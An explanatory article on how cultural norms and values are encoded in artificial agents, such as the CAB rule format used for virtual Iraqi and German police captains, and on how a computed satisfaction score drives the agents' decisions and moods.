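# Cultural norms and values in artificial agents: how they are represented and whether behaviour follows

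## What does it mean to give an agent a culture?

An artificial agent is a program that takes in a situation, chooses an action and carries it out. Since the 2000s, researchers have given some agents the norms and values of a particular culture so that they would judge and behave as people of that culture do. Many early agents were characters in training games, and their makers wrote each culture by hand into a data file. Today the agent is usually a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and a developer or user assigns the culture through instructions or further training.

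Farid and Fritz are virtual police captains from the University of Southern California, one with an Iraqi culture file and the other with a German one. A trainee playing a US Army negotiator asks the captain for help with a problem at a local market, and can offer him a bottle of alcohol. Farid's file gives high weights to religious observance and the avoidance of alcohol, so the gift lowers the number representing his comfort with the meeting. Fritz's file can set both weights to zero, so that the bottle counts as a friendly gesture. But van Lent, Core and colleagues (2008) point out in *Modeling of Culturally Affected Human Behavior* that if Fritz's file gives a high weight to honesty in office, any gift may count as an attempted bribe and lower his number too. Solomon, Hays and colleagues describe in *Evaluating a Framework for Representing Cultural Norms for Human Behavior Models* how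 the program loads the same task file for both captains, because their police work is identical, and then a different culture file and set of spoken lines for each.

### Norms, values and cultures

A norm is a shared expectation that people do or avoid a certain thing in a certain kind of situation. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* sets two conditions for a norm: enough members of a community follow an instruction, and they demand that others follow it. Queueing for coffee is a norm, but adding milk is only a widespread preference, because nobody demands that others do it. People sometimes keep demanding a behaviour after most of them have stopped doing it, so a researcher who counts behaviour and one who asks about expectations may report different norms for the same community.

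Norms are also narrow. When people in that paper's study were asked which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms were specific to the scene. Values, such as fairness, modesty or honour, are broader standards of what matters and apply to many situations. Modesty can support one norm about dress and another about showing photographs of one's wife. The older papers use the words more loosely. Van Lent's team lists "is-observant-of-Islam", "avoids-alcohol" and "is-not-corrupt" together as "sociocultural norms", although only avoiding alcohol is a norm in the strict sense. Observance and honesty are closer to values.

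Van Lent and colleagues define culture as the appearance, knowledge and behaviour common to a cultural group, which is any set of people who identify with the group through a shared trait such as nationality, religion, age, class or occupation. Personality distinguishes an individual within the group. A person can belong to several groups at once. Farid, for example, is an Iraqi, a Sunni Muslim and a policeman, and the situation affects which of these matters most. The sociologist DiMaggio (1997) similarly describes culture as working through shared mental structures that objects, media messages and conversations activate to varying degrees.

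*Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), a survey of research on language models, found that most studies define culture only at a high level, if at all, and use their datasets as a proxy for it. *CultureMINE* (2026), a later survey, lists the usual proxies (language, region, nationality and demographic group) and warns that they are not equivalent.

The choice of substitute for culture matters. Van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries and asked which three social identities mattered most to their culture. Religion or tradition came first, with 48%, while 36% chose nationality. In Nigeria, 70% chose ethnicity or tribe and only 27% chose nationality. A developer who builds a "Nigerian" agent is therefore defining culture by nationality, when many Nigerians would define it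 differently.

### Schemas: what an action counts as

The anthropologist Roy D'Andrade gave the account of culture that most influenced the builders of Farid and Fritz. In a 1989 passage quoted by Bennardo, Kronenfeld and colleagues, he defined a cultural model as "a cognitive schema that is intersubjectively shared by a social group." A schema is an organised piece of knowledge about a concept, and a word, symbol or image can trigger it. *Cultural Schemas*, a later sociological paper, emphasises that schemas are shared shortcuts that people can apply quickly and automatically.

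One type of schema is especially convenient for programmers. D'Andrade called it a constitutive rules system, a set of if-then rules that together define a concept. Solomon's team gives two rules for Islam, that if X drinks alcohol, X is not observant, and that if X gambles, X is not observant. These rules define what an action counts as, and they lead to a prohibition only for someone who also values observance. When the visitor offers Farid the bottle, the offer triggers the schema, under which accepting counts against being observant. Farid values observance highly, so accepting is undesirable to him. He needs both the rule and the value to object on these grounds. Fritz can object to the same bottle through a different rule, under which a gift to an official counts as a bribe.

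Near the end of his life, D'Andrade gave these rules even more weight. In a chapter published in 2018, he reported an anomalous finding from his own research that Japanese respondents, asked about the values of their institutions, scored only slightly higher than Americans on collectivism. He concluded that the big differences between cultures lie in "what-counts-as-what". One researcher's sample cannot settle that, but if he was right, an agent could hold all the correct values for a country and still misread most of the situations it encounters.

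A schema also does not explain what motivates someone to act on it. D'Andrade (1992), in *Schemas and motivation*, complained that saying people act as they do because their culture makes them explains nothing. People do not always follow their culture's norms, and an explanation has to account for when they do and why. Anyone who programs an agent faces the same problem, because a rule about the meaning of alcohol does not make a virtual policeman do anything.

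### Appraisal and the BDI agent

Appraisal is an agent's evaluation of an event against its own goals, norms or values. Psychologists developed the idea to explain how emotions such as fear, anger or relief arise when a person compares what has happened with what they want. EMA ("emotion and adaptation") is a computer model that ties appraisal to an agent's plans, so that an event which threatens a goal produces a corresponding emotion. A cultural agent also compares events with norms. The visitor's bottle might help Farid's police work by winning him a useful ally and still conflict with his religious standards, so the designer has to decide how to combine the two appraisals. *Modeling Culturally and Emotionally Affected Behavior* (Bulitko, Solomon and colleagues, 2008) proposes one way, a matrix-based language that runs EMA and the cultural model together.

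A BDI agent is a program built from beliefs (stored information about the world), desires (goals) and intentions (plans it has committed to). These mental terms name data structures, and the design doesn't require the program to have an inner life. The program repeatedly updates its beliefs from what it perceives, works out which goals it could now pursue, commits to a plan, executes a step and checks whether the plan still makes sense. Culture can enter this loop at several points. A schema adds a belief about what the bottle means, and a value adds a goal or changes the priority of an existing one. Norms can also act on goals. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, a prescription generates a goal, a permission affirms a goal the agent already has, and a prohibition stops the agent from pursuing one.

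### Two frameworks for comparing societies

Filling a culture file by interviewing anthropologists about every gesture is slow, so many researchers instead use surveys that place whole societies on a few scales. Two frameworks recur throughout the field.

Geert Hofstede, a widely known researcher of culture, arrived at six dimensions by comparing many countries. Each runs roughly from 0 to 100.

| Dimension | High score | Low score |
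|---|---|---|
| Individualism | People feel independent and make their own choices | People feel part of larger wholes that fix their place in life |
| Power distance | The less powerful accept and expect inequality | The less powerful do not take inequality for granted |
| Masculinity | Open competition, toughness, distinct gender roles | Cooperation, modesty, emotionally closer genders |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Anxiety about the unknown, a wish for fixed habits | Comfort with ambiguity |
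| Long-term orientation | The world changes, so people prepare for the future | The past provides a moral compass |
| Indulgence | People feel free to follow their impulses | Duty and strict norms restrain impulses |

The scores are meaningful only in comparison with one another. Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture*, a page on his own site, describes world maps of the scores as rough "climate maps" and acknowledges a good deal of variation within countries. Critics of national scores emphasize this variation much more. The Culture Factor's *The maps of the 6-D Model of National Culture* presents updated scores and renames the masculinity dimension "Motivation towards Achievement and Success". Older papers on cultural agents use the original name.

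The World Values Survey (WVS) asks people in many countries about their beliefs every few years. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used its results to draw a map with two axes. The traditional versus secular-rational axis measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The survival versus self-expression axis, as described in the *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), measures how far people plan their lives free of obligations to kin, with the most autonomy at the self-expression end. According to an older description of the map on a page at KTH, a Swedish university, the two axes explain more than 70% of the cross-national variance in ten indicators. That is a strong result about differences between countries on those indicators, but it does not mean that the axes explain 70% of the differences between individuals.

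The European Values Study's *new dataset versions* lists more than 156,000 respondents from 92 countries and regions in the joint European and world surveys behind the map, conducted from 2017 to 2022. The WVS planned its next wave for 2024 to 2026. Since the early 1980s, countries' positions relative to one another have stayed remarkably stable, but populations that grew richer and better educated moved towards the secular and self-expressive ends, so a country's score depends on when it was measured.

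Builders of hand-made agents have mostly used Hofstede's cultural dimensions as an input for generating behaviour. Researchers on language models more often use the World Values Survey (WVS) for evaluation, comparing a model's answers with those of human respondents. Neither framework contains specific behavioural rules, such as a rule about bottles.

### Who wanted such agents

The US military came first. *simulating sheiks* (2006), a press report from the Iraq war, describes a new facility at Fort Polk in Louisiana where an Army captain rehearsed making amends to a sheik, which the captain would be doing in Iraq a few weeks later. An Iraqi expatriate employed by a contractor played the sheik, while an expert in Iraqi culture took notes and later corrected the captain's mistakes.

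Trainees can practise a meeting with a virtual sheik as often as they like, without an actor. The University of Southern California built such a trainer, ELECT BiLAT, and the Army had adopted it by November 2008, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Training for Iraq, Virtually* (2008). Iraqi material ran all through the program, so adapting it to another country would have meant rewriting much of it. Farid and Fritz came out of the Culturally-Affected Behavior project, which tried to avoid this rewriting by putting culture in a separate file. In *A Language for Modeling Cultural Norms, Biases and Stereotypes*, Solomon, van Lent and colleagues (2008) hoped that anthropologists would encode their field data in the project's format to build a library of cultures for training. The developers also expected demand from international business and diplomacy.

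Social scientists instead wanted cultural agents for experiments they could not easily run on real societies. PsychSim, a program from the same period, let psychologists and sociologists simulate groups of agents that hold beliefs about one another. Researchers now also ask language models to answer questionnaires in place of human respondents.

The most recent reason for giving an agent a culture is that assistants serve users in many countries. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, argue that fitting an assistant to each individual is not enough, because the right way to treat a parent or an employer depends on shared expectations.

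### Three meanings of "culturally appropriate"

These customers need different things. *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (2026) points out that, for language models, simulating survey answers and adapting outputs to a community overlap technically but have different evaluation targets. The word "appropriate" can refer to at least three different standards.

**Conformity to the specification** means that the agent behaves as its own cultural model prescribes. A tester needs only the model and a record of the agent's behaviour, but the test does not show whether the model is correct. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026), for instance, a language model judges a conversation against a written checklist of norms. The agent scores 1 if it displayed every item, 0 if it left some out and −1 if it committed any faux pas.

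**Fidelity to the population** means that the agent does what people of the culture do or endorse, so the tester needs evidence from those people. Yao and colleagues define cultural alignment as a match with the distribution of judgments in a community. Under this definition, if six in ten Iraqi captains would refuse the bottle and four would quietly take it, a simulated force in which every captain refuses would be unfaithful, even though each captain follows the majority.

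Giving an agent a culture also means choosing between what people endorse and what they think others expect. Yao's team asked more than 700 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for both, and the two sets of answers were similar but not the same. Language models playing members of these cultures came closer to the perceived expectations than to the personal views in nearly every case, so they seem to have learned the expectations better.

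**Acceptance by members** means that people of the culture judge the agent's behaviour appropriate. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) applied this kind of test to AI-generated stories in five African communities. Members rated stories individually, then met in 15 focus groups, where they distinguished meaningful use of their culture from superficial decoration. Van Lent's team planned to measure believability through acceptance tests with users of its Army trainer, but those users are American soldiers, whose approval cannot show that Iraqis would judge Farid's behaviour appropriate.

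An agent such as Fritz can pass a test of conformity and fail a test of fidelity. His makers wrote the German file from non-expert data. If the file treats any gift as a bribe and Fritz objects to the bottle, he conforms to it perfectly. But if most German captains would decline with a smile and think no worse of the visitor, he fails on fidelity, and checking the program against its own file would not reveal the error.

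Accurate behaviour can also be unwelcome. In the survey by van Liemt and colleagues, more than 20% of respondents, and over 30% in most of the countries, said that some aspects of their culture should never appear in generative AI tools. One person in Cameroon named "ancestral libations". A virtual elder who poured a libation exactly as real elders do would be accurate but would still offend that respondent. The survey asked about AI representation in general, so it doesn't show how many people would object to a particular agent. People can also welcome an agent that departs from local practice. In a town where bribery is routine, for example, they might be very glad of an assistant that never takes part in it.

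## How does an agent score an action against a culture's norms?

The culture files for Farid and Fritz use a format called Culturally Affected Behavior (CAB), named after the project. A CAB file is a list of short rules with numbers attached. When the visitor does something, the program looks up the rules for that action, then multiplies and adds to get a single figure for how well the meeting now fits the captain's culture.

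### Rules, states and weights

Each rule has three parts: an action, a signed number and a state. A state is a description that can be more or less true of someone in the meeting. The number, which Solomon and colleagues call an effect, gives the direction and strength of the action's influence on the state. They write the rule about the bottle as *give-alcohol, −0.95, agent-is-observant-of-Islam*. (In the file, the last part begins with "agent's-view-that" because the state records what the captain believes about himself.) Another rule in the Iraqi file, *show-picture-of-wife, −0.5, agent-is-respectful-of-modesty*, covers a visitor who shows a photograph of his wife in Western clothing. A captain who looks at it comes to consider himself less respectful of modesty.

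These are D'Andrade's if-then rules with a strength added. An effect of −0.95 is close to total, and an effect of −0.5 is moderate. The team calls the effect a probability, but in the project's worked calculations the program adds it to a belief.

The team took the format from Virtual Humans, an earlier program that used it to represent practical plans. In one example, a trainee tries to persuade a doctor to move his clinic away from the fighting. The actions include supplying transport, and the states include "patients-are-helped". Writing culture in the same form let the team add a cultural network to a character's practical plans and run the same arithmetic on both.

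Every state also has a weight, which the team calls its "intrinsic utility", for how much it matters to the character compared with other states. In *Modeling Cultural Behavior for Military Virtual Training*, van den Bosch, Kerbusch and Schram (2012) give the example of respect for the elderly, which classic and modern Western culture both value, but to different extents. CAB would represent the two cultures with two files that contain the same state but give it different weights. A state that the culture considers undesirable, such as being elitist, has a negative weight.

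The last ingredient is the character's current belief in each state, meaning how far he thinks it holds at this point in the meeting. Beliefs move as the meeting goes on, while the weights and effects stay as the author wrote them. The program multiplies each belief by its weight and adds up the results:

socio-cultural satisfaction (SCS) = sum over all states of (weight × current belief)

When the visitor acts, the program adds the action's effects to the beliefs and computes the sum again. The old beliefs cancel out of the difference, which leaves:

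change in SCS = sum over all states of (weight × effect of the action)

An action is desired if it raises SCS and undesired if it lowers SCS. SCS describes the whole situation, so a captain can have a high score and still object to what the visitor has just done.

Van den Bosch's team, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, rebuilt CAB inside a BDI agent, treating CAB's actions as events and its states as beliefs. The agent applies the same test to actions it is considering. An action that would raise its SCS is consistent with its norms, and one that would lower it violates them. Whenever the agent perceives an event, it automatically adopts the goal of evaluating that event against its norms, runs a plan to do so and stores the result, building a record of which norms the other person has respected or violated so far.

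### A worked example: the bottle

Suppose the gift of alcohol affects three states. The effect on observance, −0.95, comes from the Iraqi file. The other effects and all the weights below are illustrative.

| State | Effect of the gift | Farid's weight | Farid's change | Fritz's weight | Fritz's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observant of Islam | −0.95 | 10 | −9.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Familiar with the visitor | +0.3 | 3 | +0.9 | 3 | +0.9 |
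| Not corrupt | −0.4 | 4 | −1.6 | 8 | −3.2 |
| Total | | | **−10.2** | | **−2.3** |

The gift is undesired in both cases. Farid's objection is almost entirely religious, and he would still lose 8.6 points if he cared nothing about corruption. Fritz objects only because the gift looks like a bribe. If the visitor brought a box of sweets instead, which would not affect observance, Farid's loss would shrink to 0.7 while Fritz's stayed at 2.3. A trainee who concluded from both meetings that alcohol was the problem would be wrong about Fritz. The program can report each term separately, which matters for a training tool. Van Lent and colleagues planned to evaluate the ability to explain a character's behaviour, among other things.

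The verdict can depend on a small difference in one weight. Fritz's loss over corruption exceeds his gain in familiarity only if his weight on honesty is above 2.25. At a weight of 2, the bottle becomes a welcome gift, with a score of +0.1. Nobody can tell from ethnographic notes whether a German captain's weight on honesty should be 2 or 3, so verdicts near zero deserve less trust than Farid's −10.2.

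Because the score is a sum, a visitor can also make up for an offence by doing something pleasant. If a chat about family adds 0.5 to familiarity, it adds 1.5 points to the visitor's score with Farid, and seven chats would more than cancel the bottle. This absurd result depends on letting the belief grow without limit. If a belief cannot exceed 1, familiarity can contribute at most 3 points, and no number of chats will make up for the bottle. The limits a designer sets on beliefs therefore affect which offences a visitor can repair.

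Each total depends on the size of the weights in its own file, so the two totals don't show that Farid is more than four times as offended as Fritz. The project's slides deal with this by placing the score within a range. In their example, a captain's belief that he is familiar with the visitor has a value of 0.7 and a weight of 150, and his belief that he is respectful of modesty has a value of 0.2 and a weight of 250. The products are 105 and 50, so the score is 155. On a scale from −150 to 1,710, that is a "socio-cultural comfort" of 16%. If beliefs stop at 1, these two could add up to at most 400, so the range presumably belongs to a much larger network.

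Solomon's team explains the alcohol rule as representing the idea that drinking detracts from being observant, but the action in the rule is the visitor giving the bottle. Farid's belief in his own observance therefore falls as soon as the visitor offers it, whether he would drink it, pass it on or politely refuse. A believer who turns down a drink has done nothing unobservant, and might even feel more observant for it. An author could fix this by writing separate actions for offering, accepting and refusing, each with its own effects, but the file would be longer and the author would have to think of the distinction beforehand.

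### States about what the other person believes

People in a meeting also care about what the other side thinks of them. CAB represents this with states such as "agent's-view-of-participant's-view-that-agent-is-elitist", where the agent is the virtual character and the participant is the human user. The idea comes from theory of mind, the psychological account of how people attribute beliefs, intentions and values to themselves and others.

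The best example from Solomon's team is a culture it called Shiri-Stawks, modelled on the Scots-Irish culture of Appalachia in the eastern United States. The team invented the name so that people trying out the system would not bring their existing opinions of the real culture to it. Shiri-Stawks characters dislike outside authority and elites, respect the military and gun rights, enjoy competition and have a strong sense of personal honour. If a visitor talks about his family's long military service, the character becomes more confident that the visitor is connected to the military. If the visitor brags about his home-town sports team, the character sees himself as more competitive.

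Now the visitor hands over a bottle of expensive French wine. The gift has a positive effect on four states:

- the character's view that he himself is elitist
- his view that the visitor thinks he is elitist
- his view that the visitor is elitist
- his view that he is familiar with the visitor, though this effect is small.

The character's own elitism and his supposed reputation for it both have negative weights, so the plus signs on them in these rules lower his score. Familiarity has a positive weight and raises the score a little. With illustrative effects of +0.4 on each elitism state and weights of −5, the character loses 2 points for seeing himself as elitist and another 2 for believing that the visitor sees him that way. An effect of +0.1 on familiarity, with a weight of 3, adds 0.3. Leaving aside his opinion of the visitor, the wine lowers his score by 3.7 points.

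The program has no access to what the user thinks, so it can only guess. A trainee who chose the wine at random gets the same reaction as one who meant to flatter a connoisseur. This is partly realistic, since people also guess at each other's motives. Solomon's team points out that when we know nothing personal about someone, many of our first beliefs about what they think come from stereotypes of their culture. An author can use the same kind of state to give a character such a stereotype, for example by having him start out convinced that American officers consider him backward.

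Separate states also let an author distinguish a character's own standards from concern for reputation. One character might have a large weight on being honest and a small one on seeming honest to the visitor, and another might have the reverse. Both could object to the same public gift, but only the first would object to a gift that the visitor presented as innocent.

### Changing the weights or changing the file

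The project described more than one way to change a captain's culture from Iraqi to German. In the version that van Lent and colleagues presented at a 2007 symposium, every character has the same list of norms. Each norm has a weight, set by the culture, and a degree, which depends on how far the character feels the current situation supports or challenges the norm. The weighted sum of the degrees is the character's "sociocultural comfort level". The developer changes the culture by changing the weights, and can turn a norm off by setting its weight to zero. The table above uses this method, with one column of effects for both captains.

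The 2009 prototype instead loads a separate network for each culture, so an author can also change the rules. The link between a gift and corruption could be −0.8 in a German file, −0.1 in another culture's file, and absent from a third. Under the earlier scheme, Fritz differs from Farid only in how much he cares about corruption, but with his own network he can also differ in what he considers corrupt.

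If D'Andrade was right, the big differences between cultures lie in what counts as what. For example, two captains may hate bribery equally but disagree about whether a bottle is a bribe. A developer who could adjust only the weights would have to represent this as a difference in how much they hate bribery. Both captains should object equally to an envelope of cash, but the one with the artificially low weight would hardly react.

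A shared list is quicker to adjust, though, and makes characters easier to compare, because every norm appears in every file. The drawback is that the list is long, since it has to contain every norm of every culture in the library. Its weights also depend on one another. Van Lent's team notes that a high weight on observing Islam "necessitates" a high weight on avoiding alcohol, so a developer who raises the first has to remember to raise the second. If the gift then lowers the degree of both norms, Farid is penalised twice for what is arguably one offence. The 2009 rule avoids this by linking giving alcohol directly to observance.

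The chapter by van Lent's team seems to use "weight" in one place where it should use "degree". It states that when the player offers Farid alcohol, the "weight" of the avoids-alcohol norm decreases and he becomes less comfortable. By the chapter's own definitions, the degree should decrease, because the weight records how important the norm is in Farid's culture, which the player's offer does not change. Lowering the weight could even make Farid more comfortable. With a degree of −0.95 and a weight of 10, the norm contributes −9.5 to his comfort, but with a weight of 5 it would contribute only −4.75, and each further insult would bother him less.

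Both versions assume that a developer can separate culture from the rest of a character's knowledge. Whether this is possible is a larger problem that comes up again with language models.

### The same calculation as matrices

Bulitko, Solomon and colleagues (2008), in *Modeling Culturally & Emotionally Affected Behavior*, rewrote the calculation in matrix algebra, representing a culture as a grid of numbers. In their example, a visitor who wants to help the captain's police force can give either money or uniforms that turn out to be khaki shorts.

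| State | Give financial aid | Give khaki shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Community is helped | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Respectful of modesty | 0 | −0.5 |

The visitor gives the shorts. The program multiplies the grid by a column of zeros and ones, with a 1 for the chosen action, to pick out that action's effects, +0.4 and −0.5. It adds these to the captain's current beliefs, 0.2 for helping the community and 0.9 for modesty, and gets 0.6 and 0.4. It then multiplies the new beliefs by the weights, 300 and 250, and adds the products, 180 and 100, for a score of 280. If E is the grid of effects, a the column marking the chosen action, b the current beliefs and u the weights, the new beliefs are b + Ea and the new score is u · (b + Ea).

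The same sum came to 285 before the gift. The shorts add 120 points for the community but subtract 125 for modesty, so they are slightly undesired. The example also uses one calculation for practical and cultural states, since helping the community is part of the captain's job. As written, the sum doesn't limit the beliefs. A second delivery of shorts would lower the belief in modesty to −0.1, so a working program needs a rule for the ends of the scale.

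The matrix form gives the same verdicts. Its advantages are that each step takes about one line of code, the data are entirely separate from the code, and other influences on behaviour fit into the same notation. Emotion is the first of these influences. In EMA, the appraisal model described earlier, an uncertain outcome produces hope if it is desirable and fear if it is undesirable. Once the outcome is certain, hope gives way to joy and fear to distress. Bulitko and colleagues compute hope in four lines of code, which select the states with a positive weight and a belief below 1, multiply belief by weight for each state, and add up the results.

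The example compares two plans. If the captain continues his normal duties, the chance of helping the community produces 240 points of hope. If he cooperates with a visitor who offers financial aid but demands that he clear the market, the plan produces 210 points of hope, and a 0.2 belief that he is under threat, weighted at −100, adds 20 points of fear. With hope counted as +1 and fear as −1, cooperation scores 190 against 240 for his normal duties, so the captain prefers his normal duties. The combined model calculates this emotional value together with the cultural score, and both can affect the choice of plan.

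Culture does not yet produce emotion in this arrangement. A captain can be afraid for his safety and uncomfortable about an insult to his religion, but the insult causes no fear or distress. The slides list this as future work and give the example of an agent who fears that others will see him as unobservant of Islam. For many real people, such fear would be the main effect of breaking a norm in public.

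Bulitko and colleagues also added an explicit representation of religion and personality profiles to the combined model. In the basic Iraqi file, observing Islam is one of the states of the culture, so an author who wants a Christian or secular Iraqi has to edit the culture. With religion represented separately, the author could in principle change only that part and keep most of the file. Personality can also change how much a state counts. If a timid captain counted fear as −3 instead of −1, the value of cooperation in the market example would fall from 190 to 150, with no change to his culture. Van den Bosch's team let three personality traits (openness, agreeableness and neuroticism) alter the effects of cultural norms, because trainees who meet only identical members of a culture would learn to expect too narrow a range of behaviour.

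The slides describe cultures and personalities as "just matrices", which is convenient for programmers but leaves open where the numbers come from. They raise this question and suggest machine learning from historical data as a possible answer. The Shiri-Stawks network has 36 actions, 35 states and 68 effects, so about 95% of the 1,260 possible action-state pairs are empty, and each action has fewer than two effects on average. An author still has to choose values for 68 effects and 35 weights to model meetings with two officials. Solomon and colleagues expected the anthropologists' encoding of field data to validate the CAB language. Successfully encoding a culture in CAB shows that the language can represent it, but the anthropologist may still be guessing when choosing between −0.5 and −0.7.

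### Scripts instead of sums

*Toward a Hybrid Cultural Cognitive Architecture* (Taylor and Quist, 2007) describes another American team's framework for building characters, which combines the physical and mental sides of cultural behaviour. The framework runs on Soar, a general program for modelling human thought. It draws on the same theory of schemas as CAB, but its schemas are closer to scripts, which record how a situation normally unfolds and what the people in it are trying to do.

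Sims and Taylor (2009), in *Modeling Believable Virtual Humans for Interpersonal Communication*, describe how the framework drives a virtual Arab sheikh. His schema for building rapport includes talking about health, talking about family, and offering or accepting food and drink. Talking about family consists of showing photographs, describing family members and complimenting the family. Sims and Taylor think the schema would probably suit many cultures at this level of detail. Cultures differ in more specific rules. For example, two Arab men may consider it improper to ask specifically about the women in each other's families, and an American who shows a picture of his family at the beach may break a rule of propriety.

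The program appraises each event in several ways, including how well it serves the sheikh's goals, how well it fits established norms and how surprising it is. It then produces an immediate emotional reaction and updates a running average of his emotional state. If the next step in the schema is for the trainee to compliment the family and the trainee does not, the sheikh's emotional reaction is negative.

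A CAB network has no comparable way to detect an omission. Its rules attach effects to actions, so a visitor who never compliments the family neither gains nor loses anything. An author could add an action called "fail-to-compliment-family", but another part of the program would have to determine when the failure had occurred. The sheikh also cares about order. Sims and Taylor report that business meetings in Iraq typically begin with tea and conversation before turning to business. In CAB's basic sum, tea earns the same amount before or after the business, because addition gives the same total in any order. A script can represent the difference, which matters because a hurried American officer might be impatient over tea.

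The two designs also differ in how long an offence counts. In CAB, an insult lowers a state, which stays at that level until another action raises it. In a plain running average, each event counts for less as the meeting goes on, so an early mistake fades if the trainee then behaves well.

Writing a script requires more detailed evidence. Sims and Taylor found that lists of "do's and taboos" and common gestures seldom gave them enough to build a character. To model the sheikh's gestures and other nonverbal behaviour, they collected more than 13 hours of video of Iraqis in interviews and group discussions, most of it filmed in Iraq, and identified about 200 nonverbal behaviours. An author could learn from this material when a speaker interrupts and how the other person stops him, but not from a rule such as *give-alcohol, −0.95, agent-is-observant-of-Islam*.

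## How does the score change what the agent does?

The bottle lowers Farid's score by 10.2 points, but a trainee sees only what Farid does next. In CAB, the lost points make the captain doubt the visitor's promises, so he is less willing to cooperate. The agent built at TNO uses the score more directly, to choose its response and set its mood.

### Satisfaction in place of trust

CAB's way of making decisions comes from Virtual Humans, in which the trainee plays an Army captain who has to win over the doctor. An offer of medical supplies means little to the doctor if he expects the captain to break his word. Traum, Swartout and colleagues, in *Virtual Humans for non-team interaction training*, therefore gave the doctor a level of trust in the captain, which the program computes as a weighted sum of three quantities. Solidarity rises when the captain's statements and demands fit the doctor's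 goals. Credibility rises when the captain's claims fit what the doctor already believes, and familiarity rises when the captain follows norms of politeness.

In one sample meeting, the captain says hello and immediately announces that he has orders to move the clinic. The doctor does not want to move, so solidarity falls. The captain then warns that the clinic is unsafe. The doctor does not believe him, and credibility falls too. When the doctor asks whether the Army is going to attack, the captain answers honestly that it is. Trust drops almost to zero. The doctor refuses to move and ends the meeting.

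The program uses trust to set what Solomon and colleagues call the intention probability, the character's estimate of how likely the visitor is to do what he has agreed to do. This estimate helps set the probability of each promised action. A less probable action adds less to the states it would improve, and so adds less to the value of any plan that depends on it. CAB uses the same steps but starts with socio-cultural satisfaction (SCS) instead of trust.

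The change has drawbacks. A polite visitor who made wild claims would have lost credibility with the old doctor. Under CAB, he loses none unless whoever wrote the culture file included a state for honesty and attached effects to particular lies. The captain will also distrust an officer with clumsy manners who has always kept his word.

### The captain and the market

The police captain has two plans, both of which the researchers wrote before the meeting. He starts with the default plan, carrying out his normal police duties, and switches to helping the visitor with the market as soon as that plan is worth more. The program computes a plan's value from its states, as SCS does.

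Bulitko and colleagues give figures for a version in which the visitor offers financial aid and the khaki shorts. Under the default plan, the captain has a belief of 0.8 that the community is helped, with a weight of 300, so the plan is worth 240. Under the alternative plan, that belief is 0.7, which is worth 210. He also has a belief of 0.2 that he is respectful of modesty, with a weight of 250, which adds 50. The alternative plan's total of 260 is higher than 240, so he would cooperate.

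This total assumes that the captain believes the visitor. Bulitko and colleagues then multiply the benefits of the aid and the uniforms by the intention probability, which they set to the captain's socio-cultural comfort of 16%. They do not finish the calculation, but if all of the 0.7 depends on the visitor's promises, the 210 points fall to about 34, cooperation is worth 84, and the captain stays with his normal duties.

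He would need a comfort of just over 90% to change his mind. At 16%, even a promise that was certain to help the community if kept would add only 48 points, so no such promise could change his mind. The visitor has to improve the relationship first, which is also what Traum's team wanted trainees to learn from the doctor.

The example treats modesty oddly. The intention probability does not reduce the effect of the shorts on modesty, so a captain who doubts that they will ever arrive is still fully offended by them. That is reasonable if agreeing to wear them is itself immodest. The 50 points that modesty adds to cooperation are harder to defend. The shorts damage the captain's modesty, but what remains of it still gives cooperation an advantage, because the default plan has no modesty state. Without those 50 points, cooperation would score 210 and lose to the default plan's 240. If the default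 plan also included modesty, at a belief of 0.7, say, because nobody has given him any shorts, it would gain 175 points and win easily. A fair comparison requires the same states in both plans.

The intention probability also depends on how long the culture file is. The captain's comfort is only 16% because the scale runs up to 1,710. If the file held only familiarity and modesty, and the minimum stayed the same, the scale would stop at 400 and the same score would give 55% comfort. Each further state that the captain values but does not yet believe in raises the maximum without raising his score. A captain with a detailed file can therefore begin the meeting warier than one with a less detailed file, regardless of their cultures.

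His doubts apply only to what the visitor has yet to do. By the same arithmetic, money the visitor hands over during the meeting should count in full, even if he has just insulted the captain.

Culture has less influence on how a character refuses. *Teaching Negotiation Skills through Practice and Reflection with Virtual Humans* (Core, Traum and colleagues, 2006) describes three strategies for the doctor in the older program. If he dislikes the idea of negotiating and thinks he can escape it, he changes the subject. If he cannot escape and dislikes the proposal, he attacks the proposal or the captain. Once he sees a possible gain, he bargains. These conditions depend on what he stands to gain and whether he can get away, not on culture. In a society where attacking a guest's proposal is a serious insult, a real doctor might keep changing the subject long after it was clear that the captain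 would not leave. To make the character do the same, an author would have to add a new condition.

### Choosing the most acceptable response

A BDI agent either commits to a plan or does not, so CAB's sliding probability did not fit the TNO design. Van den Bosch and colleagues had the agent compare its plans instead. After evaluating an event against its norms, the agent works out how each possible response plan would change its SCS. It picks the plan that would raise the score most or, if every plan would lower it, the one that would lower it least.

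Suppose an Arab host has three possible responses to a bottle of alcohol. Accepting it would lower his score by 40 points, refusing it angrily by 8, and declining with thanks by 2, so he declines with thanks. A CAB captain can tolerate an offence in return for a large benefit to his community, because both count towards the value of the same plan. Under the TNO rule, the agent chooses between the available plans by SCS alone. A practical goal can make a plan available, but it cannot outweigh the plan's cultural penalty.

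Some plans also require a particular level of satisfaction. The agent will not invite a visitor to dinner if its score is low, and it will criticise him only if its score is low. An agent that meets a plan's requirement may still choose a different plan. For example, an angry host who considers it shameful to criticise a guest would prefer a milder response if the author had written one.

### Mood and personality

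The TNO agent shows its score to the trainee as one of four moods: happy, neutral, angry or furious. Its mood changes when the score crosses a threshold, and a furious agent wants to end the meeting. The culture file contains the thresholds as well as the norms, so an author can make agents from one culture slower to show anger than agents from another.

Two agents with the same culture file can react differently. To avoid stereotyped behaviour, van den Bosch's team scored each agent on five personality traits from a standard psychological model. Neuroticism is one of the three that alter the effects of norms, so a neurotic agent can lose more points than a calm one over the same offence. Neuroticism and extraversion also influence the agent's mood, and an extravert is more likely than an introvert to respond aggressively when someone breaks a norm. Conscientiousness, the fifth trait, has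 no effect. This omission is surprising because the trait includes a sense of duty, which might make a person take norms more seriously.

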